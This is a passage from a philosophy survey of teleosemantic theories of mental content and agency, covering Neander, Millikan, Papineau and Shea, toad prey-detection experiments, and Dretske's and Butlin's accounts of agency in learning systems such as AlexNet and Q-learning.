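Neander kept the idea that perceptual content depends on causes but dropped the requirement of certainty. A sensory system, she argued, has *response functions*: selection favoured it for going into certain states when certain things affected it. A state represents whatever the system has the function of producing it in response to. More exactly, a state R of a sensory system S represents that C is present, and not that some nearer cause is present, if

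1. selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs, and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing Rs in response to the nearer cause, it did so because this was a means of producing Rs in response to Cs, and not the other way round.

The second clause is her answer to the distality problem. Our ancestors responded to light as a means of responding to chairs and trees, not the other way around.

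The first clause also limits how distant the content can be, because a system can produce a state in response to something only if that thing affects it. Suppose Neander's theory covered the magnetic bacteria. The absence of oxygen doesn't make the magnetosome turn, so the magnetosome couldn't represent oxygen. The earth's field does affect it, through the local field, so its content would be the direction of the earth's field. A bar magnet would then cause a genuine error about the direction of the earth's field, not about where the sediment is.

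Neander's theory covers only perception. It isn't meant to explain a thought about tomorrow, since tomorrow cannot have caused it. The theory also faces objections as an account of perception. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether its second clause is consistent with the basic idea of a response function. Todd Ganson argues that animals judge distance from cues that correlate with distance but have no causal relation to it, and that her theory can't count these judgements as being about distance.

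### Toads and artificial worms

On Neander's account, content depends on what a sensory system responds to, so experiments provide direct evidence about it. The standard case is prey-catching in amphibians, which Jörg-Peter Ewert's group at the University of Kassel studied in the common toad. *Question of Prey Feature Detectors* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) compared the behaviour of toads with the activity of nerve cells at several points along the visual pathway.

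The stimuli were black shapes moving across a white background. The starting shape was a square with 2.5 mm sides, shown 70 mm from the toad's eye, where it spanned about two degrees of the visual field. The experimenters made it 2, 4, 8 and 10 times as long. In the "worm" series the long side lay along the direction of movement, and in the "antiworm" series it lay across it. The longest worm and the longest antiworm were the same 25 mm stripe, turned through a right angle. Toads turn towards prey before they snap at it, so the experimenters counted how many times per minute each of 20 toads turned. The toads preferred worms to antiworms, and they turned less often as the antiworms got longer.

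The team also recorded from single neurons in paralysed toads: three classes in the retina, one in the pretectal thalamus, and two in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye. For each class, they calculated how closely the neurons' firing rate followed the toads' turning rate as the stripes got longer.

| Class of neuron | Location | Neurons recorded | Correlation with behaviour, antiworms | Correlation with behaviour, worms |
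|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Pretectal thalamus | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six classes of neurons match the behaviour closely for worms, so only the antiworms distinguish them. The T5(2) neurons match the behaviour best, but each correlation is based on average responses to stripes of five lengths, and the neural recordings came from toads that couldn't move. The figures alone do not show that T5(2) neurons help a toad catch prey.

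Later work provides better evidence for that. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from the same class of neuron, now called T5.2, in toads that were free to move. When a worm-like stripe entered the neuron's part of the visual field, its firing rate rose steeply, and shortly after the peak the toad began to turn. The same stripe in the antiworm position produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Schürg-Pfeiffer's *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* likewise reports that prey objects activate these neurons best. After the experimenters destroyed tissue in the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits the tectum, neither the neuron nor the toad still distinguished worms from antiworms. Electrical stimulation of the layer of the tectum that contains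 these cells makes a toad turn or snap as though prey were there.

On Neander's theory, the T5.2 response represents, roughly, something small and elongated moving in the direction of its length. The response plausibly got its function from selection, because newly metamorphosed toads show the preference without any experience of catching prey, while tadpoles, which eat plants, don't have it. This fits Neander's theory better than Dretske's, which requires the animal to learn. Neander's theory also allows for errors. When an electrode triggers the response in a toad facing an empty background, the toad represents a moving thing that isn't there. After the damage to the thalamus, a toad misrepresents an antiworm as worm-shaped.

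Ewert's group also varied the size and distance of a moving square. The responses of cells in the retina depended on the angle the square spanned at the eye, whereas those of tectal neurons in freely moving toads depended on its actual size. A square twice as wide at twice the distance casts the same image, so the tectal response cannot represent the width of the image. A sceptic could still propose that it represents some combination of image width and cues to distance, which only the second clause excludes.

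Reversing the contrast of a moving stripe gives a subtler test. Toads snap at the leading end of a black stripe on a white background, where a worm's head would be. If the stripe is white on black, they snap at the trailing end and usually miss. Ewert explains that in both cases toads aim at the place where the light dims, which is the front of a dark stripe but the back of a light one. If the toad represented only dimming, it would not be mistaken. But if selection favoured responding to dimming as a means of responding to the front of dark prey, then by the second clause the toad has misrepresented where the front is. This seems the better description, since it explains why the toad misses.

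The experiments also show where the theory is vague. Ewert and colleagues found that T5(2) neurons were selective but not *specific*, because they preferred worms but also fired for other shapes. Neander's definition concerns a state that is either present or absent, but firing rates vary by degree. If a single impulse counts as the state, a healthy toad misrepresents every antiworm that produces one. If only a burst counts, the definition needs a minimum burst size. Ewert and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects how probable it is that a stimulus belongs to the category of prey, in which case it might represent a probability. But they define that category by what toads try to catch, so calling the neurons "prey detectors" doesn't show that they represent prey rather than a shape.

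On Neander's account, a toad that lunges at a strip of card makes no visual error, because the card really is small, elongated and moving. Theories that derive content from how the animal uses the state imply that it does make an error. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that toads stop responding to repeated stimuli partly so that they don't keep approaching leaves in the wind. But toads get used to any worm-like object that appears repeatedly, so a toad that stops isn't necessarily correcting a mistake.

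### Direction without truth?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that selection can give a state the function of guiding an animal's responses to a particular kind of thing, and that the state can fail, but they deny that such states have content. They attribute to them only "Ur-intentionality", a directedness towards things in the world that involves no truth or falsity. The toad's neuron would be directed at small moving things without representing that anything is the case. They argue that a state could guide behaviour in very complex ways and still lack the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". In their view, content depends on social practices.

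Mann and Pain (2021) reply in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* by separating two demands in this objection. The first is that a state with content must be able to be true or false, and the second is that it must present its object in a particular way. Suppose Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested, then hears that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died and is distraught. He doesn't know that they were the same man. Hutto and Myin would say that Fred's two beliefs differ in content and that functions can't explain the difference. Mann and Pain answer that the contents are the same. Fred has two mental files on one man, linked to different names and memories, and the second belief upsets him because it uses the file on his neighbour. Whether or not that is right about Fred, a theory of content can explain truth and falsity without accepting the second demand.

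Mann and Pain argue that the critics' objection about truth assumes a theory that combines correlation with function, and that Millikan's theory doesn't do this. Smoke correlates with fire whether or not anyone uses the smoke, but a signal in Millikan's sense exists because selection shaped the part that makes it and the part that acts on it to work together. Its truth condition is the state of affairs it must match for the part that acts on it to do its job in the normal way. A signal produced by accident just as a fly passes is therefore true by luck, although on Dretske's definition it indicates nothing. Mann and Pain concede that Dretske's and Neander's theories do seem to combine correlation with function, so their reply doesn't defend either theory.

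John Haugeland raised a related doubt. Imagine birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A rare pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the birds' yellow-detecting mechanism, although the striped butterflies are good to eat. Haugeland held that we can't say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, since biology provides no standard beyond how normal birds work. But selected-effect functions do provide one, because the mechanism spread by keeping birds away from yellow butterflies, while responding to stripes only made them miss meals. Neander can therefore say that every normal bird misrepresents the stripes.

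Hutto and Myin could call this a failure of function without calling it false. Mann and Pain worry that the disagreement would then be merely verbal, because both sides describe the same mechanisms, histories and failures. They think describing signals as true or false is justified because a signal's truth or falsity explains why the animal succeeds or fails. Neander can't always use this defence. When a toad snaps at a leaf, its visual state is true on her theory, but it gets nothing to eat. She would answer that perceptual content explains what a toad can tell apart, and the antiworm experiments support her on that. But to explain whether the toad gets fed, we need to know whether it snapped at food.

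## How does use settle meaning and aims?

Millikan holds that a toad that snaps at a strip of card is mistaken, because the card won't feed it. Her theory, like Papineau's and Nicholas Shea's, starts from how an animal uses its inner states, so all three bear on the animal's goals as well as on what it represents.

### Producers, consumers and a mapping rule

For Millikan, a representation always stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and at least one *consumer*, which responds to it. Selection or learning must have shaped the two to cooperate. The producer and consumers can be whole animals, as when a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive. They can also be parts of one animal, as in a frog, where the visual system produces a signal and motor mechanisms respond by flicking out the tongue.

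To work out what a splash represents, we start with the consumers and ask what their response is for. Beavers dive when they hear a splash because diving has saved earlier beavers from predators. We then look only at the occasions when diving did save them. For it to work, danger had to be nearby. Millikan calls this a *Normal* condition, even if it is uncommon, because it helps explain how consumers succeeded on the occasions that kept their kind in existence.

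The time and place of a splash are also part of the signal. A splash at the north end of a pond at dusk represents danger at the north end at dusk. What Millikan calls a *mapping rule* pairs each possible signal with a state of the world. Changes in the signal must correspond systematically to changes in what it represents.

The honeybee's waggle dance has a more complex rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and makes short waggling runs, whose length and direction vary with the position of the flowers. Suppose, to simplify, that each second of waggling represents a kilometre, and that the run's angle from vertical matches the angle between the flight path and the sun. A two-second run 40 degrees to the right of vertical then represents nectar two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. Bees that followed such dances in the past found nectar because it was at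 the location that the rule assigned to the dance. The rule gives a three-second run at 75 degrees a content even if no bee has ever made one, so a particular signal doesn't need its own history to have content.

Millikan's theory is much less demanding than Dretske's, on which an occasional fox kept Joan's state K from indicating cats. For Millikan, K only has to have matched cats often enough for its consumers to benefit. Her theory also has an answer to the distality problem. A frog's signal has to match the food, because neither the light from a fly nor the image on the retina feeds the frog.

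But snapping would have done ancestral frogs no good without oxygen, so one might worry that the signal represents oxygen as well as food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters of Millikan reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal, and oxygen is present whether or not the frog is signalling. Neander's harder objection is that a frog doesn't benefit from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so the signal should apparently represent *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of matching such a specific condition only if information about infection and crows reached the frog's eye, and none does.

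This answer probably doesn't work. If most flies are healthy, whatever reaches the eye correlates with healthy food almost as well as with food. Millikan can't insist on a perfect correlation, because small, dark, moving things aren't always food either.

### An alarm that is usually false

A signal can be false most of the time and still represent danger. Suppose drifting logs prompt nine splashes in ten and a predator prompts the other one. A beaver loses 1 unit in energy and feeding time whenever it dives. If a predator is there and the beaver doesn't dive, the predator catches it, and the beaver loses 100 units. Diving always prevents capture. The losses over 100 splashes are as follows.

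| Response | Cost over 10 true alarms | Cost over 90 false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dive | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Never dive | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Diving at every splash saves 990 units on the true alarms and wastes 90 on the false ones, for a net saving of 900. Selection therefore favours diving because of the occasions when a predator is present, although logs prompt splashes nine times as often. A theory that equates a signal's content with its most frequent cause would imply that the splash represents logs, even though logs don't explain why beavers still dive.

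If *p* is the proportion of alarms that are true, ignoring a splash does 100*p* units of harm on average and diving does 1, so diving is better whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 100. If predators became so rare that fewer than 1 in 100 alarms were true, selection would start to favour beavers that ignored splashes.

Papineau uses a similar case to answer critics such as Burge, who object that evolution favours useful representations, not true ones. Suppose clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the "eagle" calls that vervet monkeys make. A wasted glance at the sky does little harm compared with missing an eagle, but it brings no benefit, so producing false alarms is not the call's function. He adds that a false belief can lead to success by luck. If a thirsty monkey heads for a dried-up stream and comes across a pool on the way, its thirst has served its purpose, but the belief has not performed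 its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream.

### States that direct as well as describe

The beaver's tail splash represents danger, but it also gets other beavers under water. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) contrasts directive representations, such as the shopper's list, with descriptive ones. A descriptive representation has a truth condition, which must hold for its users to do their job in the way that selection or learning shaped them to. For example, a man's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help him keep dry only if there is one there, but the belief doesn't have the function of putting it there. His desire to keep dry is directive because it does have the function of keeping him dry.

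Millikan's account allows for most desires to go unsatisfied, since an item can have a function it rarely performs. Even a new desire, such as one to climb Mount Everest backwards, gets a function from the mechanisms that form and act on desires, just as a new pattern on a chameleon's skin gets the function of hiding the animal. Millikan also attributes functions to desires that nothing could satisfy, such as the desire to square the circle. This is less convincing, because it is hard to see how anything could have the function of bringing about the impossible.

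Some states describe and direct at once. Millikan calls these *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call has the function of bringing her chicks to food, so it directs them to come and eat. It can do this only if the food is there, so it also describes food as being there. The call presumably moves the chicks directly, without their forming a belief about the food, combining it with a desire to eat, and inferring that they should go. A bee dance likewise represents both where the nectar is and where to go. There is evidence that a bee following a dance first marks the place on an inner map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there, Millikan regards the mark as pushmi-pullyu too.

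These states are simpler than beliefs and desires. An animal can't use a belief without a goal, or a desire without some information about how to satisfy it, so one with separate beliefs and desires must be able to combine them by making inferences. If Millikan is right, an animal can pursue something without a separate state that represents its goal.

Something can reliably produce an effect without directing anything, though. The heart's contractions distribute nutrients, but they do not instruct the blood to do so. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. For example, someone who intends to get a missing ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A bee dance passes this test because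 the bees that follow it must fly differently in different winds to reach the same place. A motor neuron that can only make its muscle contract fails the test. A signal that could produce only one fixed flick of a frog's tongue would also fail, so it would not represent an aim.

The test depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are different behaviours, the heart might pass. Ward suggests that the explanatory context could determine this, or that two behaviours differ only if the consumer treats them differently. She acknowledges that the first suggestion makes representation relative to context and that the second may be circular. Her own test concerns what a state can cause, but she notes that teleosemanticists could require the state to have the *function* of bringing about the outcome.

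### Papineau: desires first

Papineau explains the content of desires and uses it to explain the content of beliefs. A desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing. Past selection favoured the ability to form that type of desire because of this effect. The selection may have been natural selection or learning in which the effect served as a reward. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with.

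Suppose a woman wants food, and this desire and a belief B together cause her to go to the fridge. Going there will get her food if the fridge contains food, so B is the belief that the fridge contains food. This isn't circular, because the explanation identifies B by what it causes her to do, not by what it is about.

But no one acts on a single belief. The woman also believes that the fridge is in the kitchen, so her success depends on the fridge being there and having food in it. Papineau therefore applies his rule to sets of beliefs, and finds the content of each belief by comparing sets that contain it. B may later combine with a belief that the fridge is now in the garage. Going to the garage will then succeed if the fridge is there and has food in it. The two sets share one success condition, that there is food in the fridge, so this is B's content.

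Even if all her beliefs are true, the fridge door may jam or the floor may give way. If B's content included everything needed to guarantee success, it would also be about doors and floors. Papineau's later definition, on which a state represents the condition that will "ensure" success, has the same problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear how best to change his account. He could use the reply about oxygen and exclude conditions that hold whether or not she has the belief. But then the truth of her beliefs would no longer guarantee success, so he would have to drop the guarantee from his definition.

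The definition of desire faces counterexamples too. If John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, he may be the first person to want this, in which case selection can't have favoured the desire because of its effects. Wanting to die has never helped anyone survive, and wanting sunny weather does nothing to produce it. Papineau could use his reply to a similar objection about beliefs. Basic desires and beliefs would give people concepts, such as *bury* and *tree*, which they could recombine into desires that selection never favoured. This answer is sensible, though only a sketch, and it would mean that Papineau's definition applies directly only to basic desires.

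Another objection is that even a basic desire has many effects. A desire for water makes someone move, gets water into the body, and contributes to survival and reproduction. Papineau answers that a desire's content is its *specific function*, the most immediate effect the desire is supposed to have at the level of analysis where it appears as a single component. A heart performs its specific function if it pumps, even if the lungs have failed and the blood carries no oxygen. Likewise, a desire for water has performed its specific function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach isn't working properly. This rules out survival and reproduction as the content. It less obviously rules out movement, which is a more immediate effect than getting water.

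### Shea: robust and stabilised outcomes

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) also ties content to success, but he doesn't require separate producers and consumers, which may be hard to identify in a brain with many interconnected parts. His theory is about states simpler than ordinary beliefs and desires. He thinks the systems that have them typically share three features.

One is that they produce *robust* outcomes, meaning the same outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A ball that shakes itself would reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but this is not a robust outcome, because nothing the ball detects affects its shaking. Shea also doesn't count small variations as different inputs. A mechanism that goes into some state at 20°C may also do so at 19.5 and 20.5, but these are all inputs of one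 type. A rise in light levels that has the same effect is an input of another type. No target object has to be present, so the definition can cover Scheffler's cat as well as an animal foraging for food that isn't there.

The outcomes are also *stabilised*, meaning that producing them in the past helps to explain why the system produces them now. They can be stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by contributing to an individual organism's survival. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This often takes it to safety, so having survived by tumbling before may partly explain why a bacterium tumbles today. Shea lists these processes because Wright's general definition of function covers too much. If gas from a leaking hose poisons everyone who comes to mend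 it, the leak persists because of its effects, but leaking isn't the hose's function.

Finally, the system achieves these outcomes by means of internal states with *exploitable relations* to the world. Some of these relations are correlations, such as the one between a toad's neural activity and small moving objects. Others are structural correspondences, as when relations among parts of an inner map mirror relations among places. According to Shea, the features occur together because selection and learning favour robust outcomes, and relying on exploitable relations is a good way to achieve them. A state's content depends on which of its relations to the world explains how the system achieves its outcomes. Some critics think these conditions are too easy to meet. Content may also turn out too specific, as it did with the infected fly, because it again depends on success.

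### What does the frog represent?

Two further theories give different answers about what the frog's signal represents. Nicholas Agar thinks it represents *small, dark, moving frog food*, which combines all the properties that contributed to selection. Manolo Martínez thinks it represents the natural kind whose members tend to have these properties together, which here is roughly the kind *fly*.

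To compare the answers, suppose three things set off the signal: a dark pellet rolling past; a small, dark, edible beetle walking by; and a pale, motionless grub that is edible but sets off the signal only because of a fault in the eye. The entries for Papineau and Shea assume that the relevant outcome is getting food.

| Theory | What the signal represents | Pellet | Beetle | Grub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
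| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True | True | False |
| Millikan | Frog food | False | True | True |
| Papineau (2016) | The condition in which snapping achieves its specific end, presumably that there is food | False | True | True |
| Shea | The condition whose relation to the signal explains successful snapping, presumably that there is food | False | True | True |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | False | True | False |
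| Martínez | Roughly, a fly | False | False | False |

Fodor argued that a frog's history can't determine which of these answers is right. Suppose that in the frog's natural environment all flies are small, dark and moving, everything small, dark and moving is a fly, and flies are the frog's only food. The theories then differ only over pellets, beetles and grubs that no frog has ever met. According to Fodor, if it was adaptive for frogs to snap at flies, it was equally adaptive for them to snap at small, dark, moving things. This is one form of *functional indeterminacy*, in which the facts about an item's function do not single out one content.

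The properties may always occur together, but they have different effects. If we replaced the fly with a pellet, the frog's eye would respond the same way, but the frog would get no nourishment. Neander can therefore reply that selection never favoured a visual response to nutritional value, because the visual system isn't sensitive to it. For Millikan, catching flies was useful to frogs because flies were food.

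Another form of indeterminacy comes from chains of effects like those of the antelopes' haemoglobin, and it remains even if the properties don't always occur together. The frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them and so fed it. Neander bases content on an early link in this chain and Millikan on a later one, and the history of selection doesn't show which is right. Choosing between them requires deciding what the content is supposed to explain. Neander and Peter Schulte argue that Millikan's choice fits badly with mainstream vision science, in which the visual system represents the surface features of objects before any deeper properties that matter to survival.

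Others accept the indeterminacy. Papineau used to think that the mental states of creatures without beliefs and desires had no determinate contents, though he has since changed his mind. Dennett sees no problem with indeterminacy in the frog's case. Karl Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness and argues there is good reason to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires. The indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog.

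### The kimu

Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan concerns imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only for this reason.

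On Millikan's theory, B represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, because B's match with red didn't help the kimu survive. Pietroski objects that today's kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it. It seems more natural to say that the kimu see red and like it. Neander's theory fits this better, since it holds that B represents red because that is what the mechanism responds to.

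Millikan accepts the consequence. She argues that the property a state represents need not be the one that causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nutritional value is invisible. Her argument shows that a creature can represent something invisible, but not that the kimu do. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But wanting to see red is reason enough, since people get up early to watch sunrises. It also explains why the kimu would walk over to the flag, which a desire to avoid snorf does not.

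The case is less clear for theories that give learning a bigger role. Suppose a young kimu tries several paths and keeps to one because it leads to a view of something red. On Papineau's theory, learning has then favoured the kimu's desire because it led to the sight of red, while natural selection favoured the same kind of desire because it got kimu away from snorf. Papineau needs a reason to prefer one of these effects. The idea of a specific function suggests seeing red, because the desire has done its job once the kimu reaches the view, even if a snorf has followed it up the hill.

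### Where do goals come from?

On Millikan's theory, goals come from the functions of the mechanisms that use representations. These mechanisms have their functions because of past successes, and directive representations can specify particular outcomes for them to bring about. For Papineau, an animal's goals come from its desires and other motivational states, each of which has the function of producing a certain result. A simpler creature's goals come from the specific ends of its systems that use representations. For Shea, goals come from outcomes that a system achieves robustly and that natural selection, learning or survival has stabilised.

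These theories allow an animal to have goals other than survival and reproduction. In one of Shea's examples, a person learns to press the F key when a certain picture appears, because earlier presses earned her points that she can exchange for money. Her ancestors weren't selected for earning points on a keyboard. But earning points has stabilised her behaviour, so Shea can count it as something the behaviour is for without first explaining why money motivates her. Papineau can say that learning has given her a desire for points, and Millikan can say that her new habit gets its function from the learning mechanism that produced it.

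The theories differ over what has the function. Millikan assigns functions to consumers, which in the frog are the mechanisms for catching prey, and Papineau assigns them to desires, which are states of a person. Neither assignment shows that the whole frog or person has a goal. Shea's theory concerns outcomes that whole systems produce, which comes closer to what the claim about agency requires. But he allows that a component may sometimes count as a system in its own right, so both an animal and its temperature-regulating system might qualify.

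## When is a user of information an agent?

When someone steps out of a dark hallway into the sun, their pupils shrink. Cells in the eye respond to the brightness, and selection plausibly shaped those cells and the muscles of the iris to work together, so on Millikan's theory the signal between them may well have content. But shrinking one's pupils isn't an action, as putting on sunglasses is. So we can know what a state represents, and even what it is supposed to bring about, without knowing whether anyone has acted.

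### Information for the sake of goals

Bogdan (1994) argues in *Grounds for Cognition* that organisms' goals explain their cognition. Organisms process data, form concepts and solve problems to get information that bears on their behaviour. They need this information to find and identify their goals and guide themselves to them. They have goals because their genes program them to maintain and replicate themselves by dealing with their surroundings in goal-directed ways.

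Bogdan takes his method from evolutionary biologists, who ask what job an organ does before asking how it works. We can explain a skunk's smell by describing the molecules it secretes, but any other foul-smelling molecules would have protected it just as well. Similarly, he thinks organisms have cognitive mechanisms because those mechanisms guide them to their goals. An organism needs very little guidance of its own if its goal is crude and nearby and its behaviour is a reflex. The laws of nature then provide most of the guidance, as the slope of the earth's magnetic field does for Dretske's bacteria. More specific and distant goals require internal signs of the properties that reveal them. Creatures that can combine such signs and model situations in advance can also create new goals, through desires and plans. Bogdan thinks a robot would have goals too if it ran means-end programs that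 maintained and replicated its internal structure.

If Bogdan is right, it is no accident that the organisms that use information are the ones with goals. But he is explaining why cognition exists, and his explanation applies to the pupil reflex as well as to putting on sunglasses, since the reflex also helps an animal see where it is going. To separate what an animal does from what merely happens in it, we need to know how information comes to control a particular piece of behaviour.

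### What the thinking has to explain

Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Dretske's view that an agent must be more than a thinker and a doer: "The thinking must explain the doing." Dretske wanted an action to depend on what the agent thinks, because a thought might cause a movement without its content making any difference. For example, a climber who shouts "rope!" may start an avalanche, but the sound starts it, whatever the word means.

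Dretske's account begins with the question we ask about an action. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that "Why did my arm rise?" differs from "Why did I raise my arm?", since my arm may rise without my raising it. Dretske took the second question to be about a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. A *triggering cause* sets off this process on a particular occasion. A *structuring cause* explains why the system is arranged so that C causes M rather than something else. When a room cools to 19.5 degrees, the drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to switch on the heater. The electrician's work explains why it switches on the heater rather than the washing machine.

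In another example from Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Brain activity could likewise trigger a person's movement, while facts about what that activity represents explain why it produces that movement.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's requirements as three conditions. For a system's output of type B to be an action,

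1. internal states of some type R must correlate with a feature E of the environment;
2. the system must learn to produce outputs of type B when it is in R; and
3. it must learn this partly because R correlates with E.

A particular output is then an action if R causes it by the route that learning established.

Suppose a bird is pecking at various things, and its visual system goes into state R when red pellets are in view. When it pecks the pellets, their good taste strengthens the connection between R and pecking. If R had occurred at random, pecking during R would have brought no more food than pecking at other times, and the connection would not have formed. The correlation between R and red pellets therefore helps explain why R now makes the bird peck. Dretske concludes that R has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird in some sense thinks they are there. According to Ludwig,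 Dretske identifies a basic desire for something with the tendency to form such connections when the movement brings that thing. On this view, the bird's desire for tasty food is its tendency to connect what it sees with whatever movement then gets it tasty food.

A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heater, but it didn't learn to connect the two. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but it didn't learn that connection either. Botanists say the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators, but Dretske objected that it would change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

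### Why must the agent have learned?

Dretske's objection is true of one plant in one summer. Over many generations, though, selection presumably favoured the change in flower colour because it attracted pollinators at the right time of year. If so, the correlation between the plant's internal state and the season helps explain why that state causes the change, just as the correlation between R and pellets helps explain the bird's pecking. Dennett asked in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) why learning has to set up the connection, when evolution or a designer could do it.

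One answer is that plants and simple devices would otherwise be agents. Butlin rightly calls this unsatisfying, since it only repeats the verdict that Dennett was questioning. A better answer appeals to autonomy, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig understand, in their AI textbook, as a degree of independence from the designers' knowledge. A thermostat acts on what the electrician knew about heaters, so we might say that it is carrying out her plan, but nobody designed the gilia. Butlin suggests that autonomy may also require independence from whatever information contributed to a system's initial form, including what selection has built into the genes. It is unclear why inheriting information should make a plant less autonomous than acquiring it would. Butlin says there is more to be said about this, but he grants Dretske the point.

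A defender of Dretske could argue instead that selection doesn't explain what individuals do. It keeps some plants and eliminates others, so it explains why most gilias change colour but perhaps not why this one does, just as a choir's auditions explain why its members can sing but not why Maria can. Learning, by contrast, changes the individual. This would be a principled reason to require learning if selection were like an audition. But this gilia, unlike a choir member, descends from those selected earlier, and it has its genes partly because its ancestors' flowers attracted pollinators.

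Dretske's requirement also implies that the first time one of Ewert's toads turns towards worm-like prey, the turn isn't an action, because a newly metamorphosed toad does this without any experience of catching prey. The same movement a month later might be an action, if catching worms had strengthened the connection in the meantime. This is odd, because the toad seems to be after food both times, though perhaps experience makes it a better example of an agent.

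In 1993 Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. An engineer can build a system that learns without deciding which connections it will end up with. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* likewise argues that Dretske's general approach is consistent with a more modest version of AI's classical ambitions.

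### Does content arrive too late?

Ludwig argues that even in a learner, Dretske's account doesn't let thoughts explain behaviour. According to Dretske, R represents pellets only once learning has given it control over pecking. R gained that control because it had correlated with pellets earlier, when it didn't yet represent anything. Its content therefore comes too late to explain why R causes pecking. Dretske could reply that mentioning the content is a way of pointing to the earlier correlation. Ludwig answers that we might as well mention the correlation itself, and that the content still plays no causal role.

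He also objects that a belief can lead to many different behaviours. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted him may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on his other beliefs and desires. If learning once connected the belief to shouting, that may explain why he shouted then, but not why he now plots quietly. Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a role in combination with other states, rather than a fixed connection to one movement. But then simple reinforcement, which explained the bird's pecking, no longer adequately explains how the belief gets its role.

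These are serious problems for Dretske's view that content explains action. They are less serious for the three conditions, which require only a correlation, and for the claim that agents use stored *information*. The bird's pecking still depends on information about pellets. But if Dretske gave up the explanatory role of content, meeting the conditions would no longer show that the bird's thoughts govern what it does, and he would lose his link between agency and intentionality.

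### An image classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin objects that the three conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training algorithm compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the network's connections to make the right answer more probable. Eventually, images of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity, which makes the network assign a high probability to "panda". Training preserves this link because the pattern correlates with images of pandas. AlexNet has therefore learned to respond selectively, using internal states that carry information, so it meets all three conditions. Yet it performs a function, as a heart does, without seeming to pursue anything.

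Butlin traces the difference between AlexNet and an agent to how AlexNet learned. In *supervised learning*, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the system's outputs don't affect what it receives next. If AlexNet mistakes a panda for a bear, the mistake doesn't change which picture it gets next. In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a numerical reward after each output, but the reward doesn't specify what the best output would have been. The system's outputs also affect which situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to choose an output that brings little reward now but leads to a situation where it can get more.

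On Butlin's *instrumental view*, an entity is an agent if and only if

1. at least some of its outputs are selective responses to its inputs, and they result from a process that includes learning; and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and that the process has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with the environment.

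### How a later reward gives value to an earlier step

Butlin illustrates this sensitivity with *Q-learning*, the method behind DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect, now and later, if it takes action a in state s. After each action it calculates an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

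where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The program then changes Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate.

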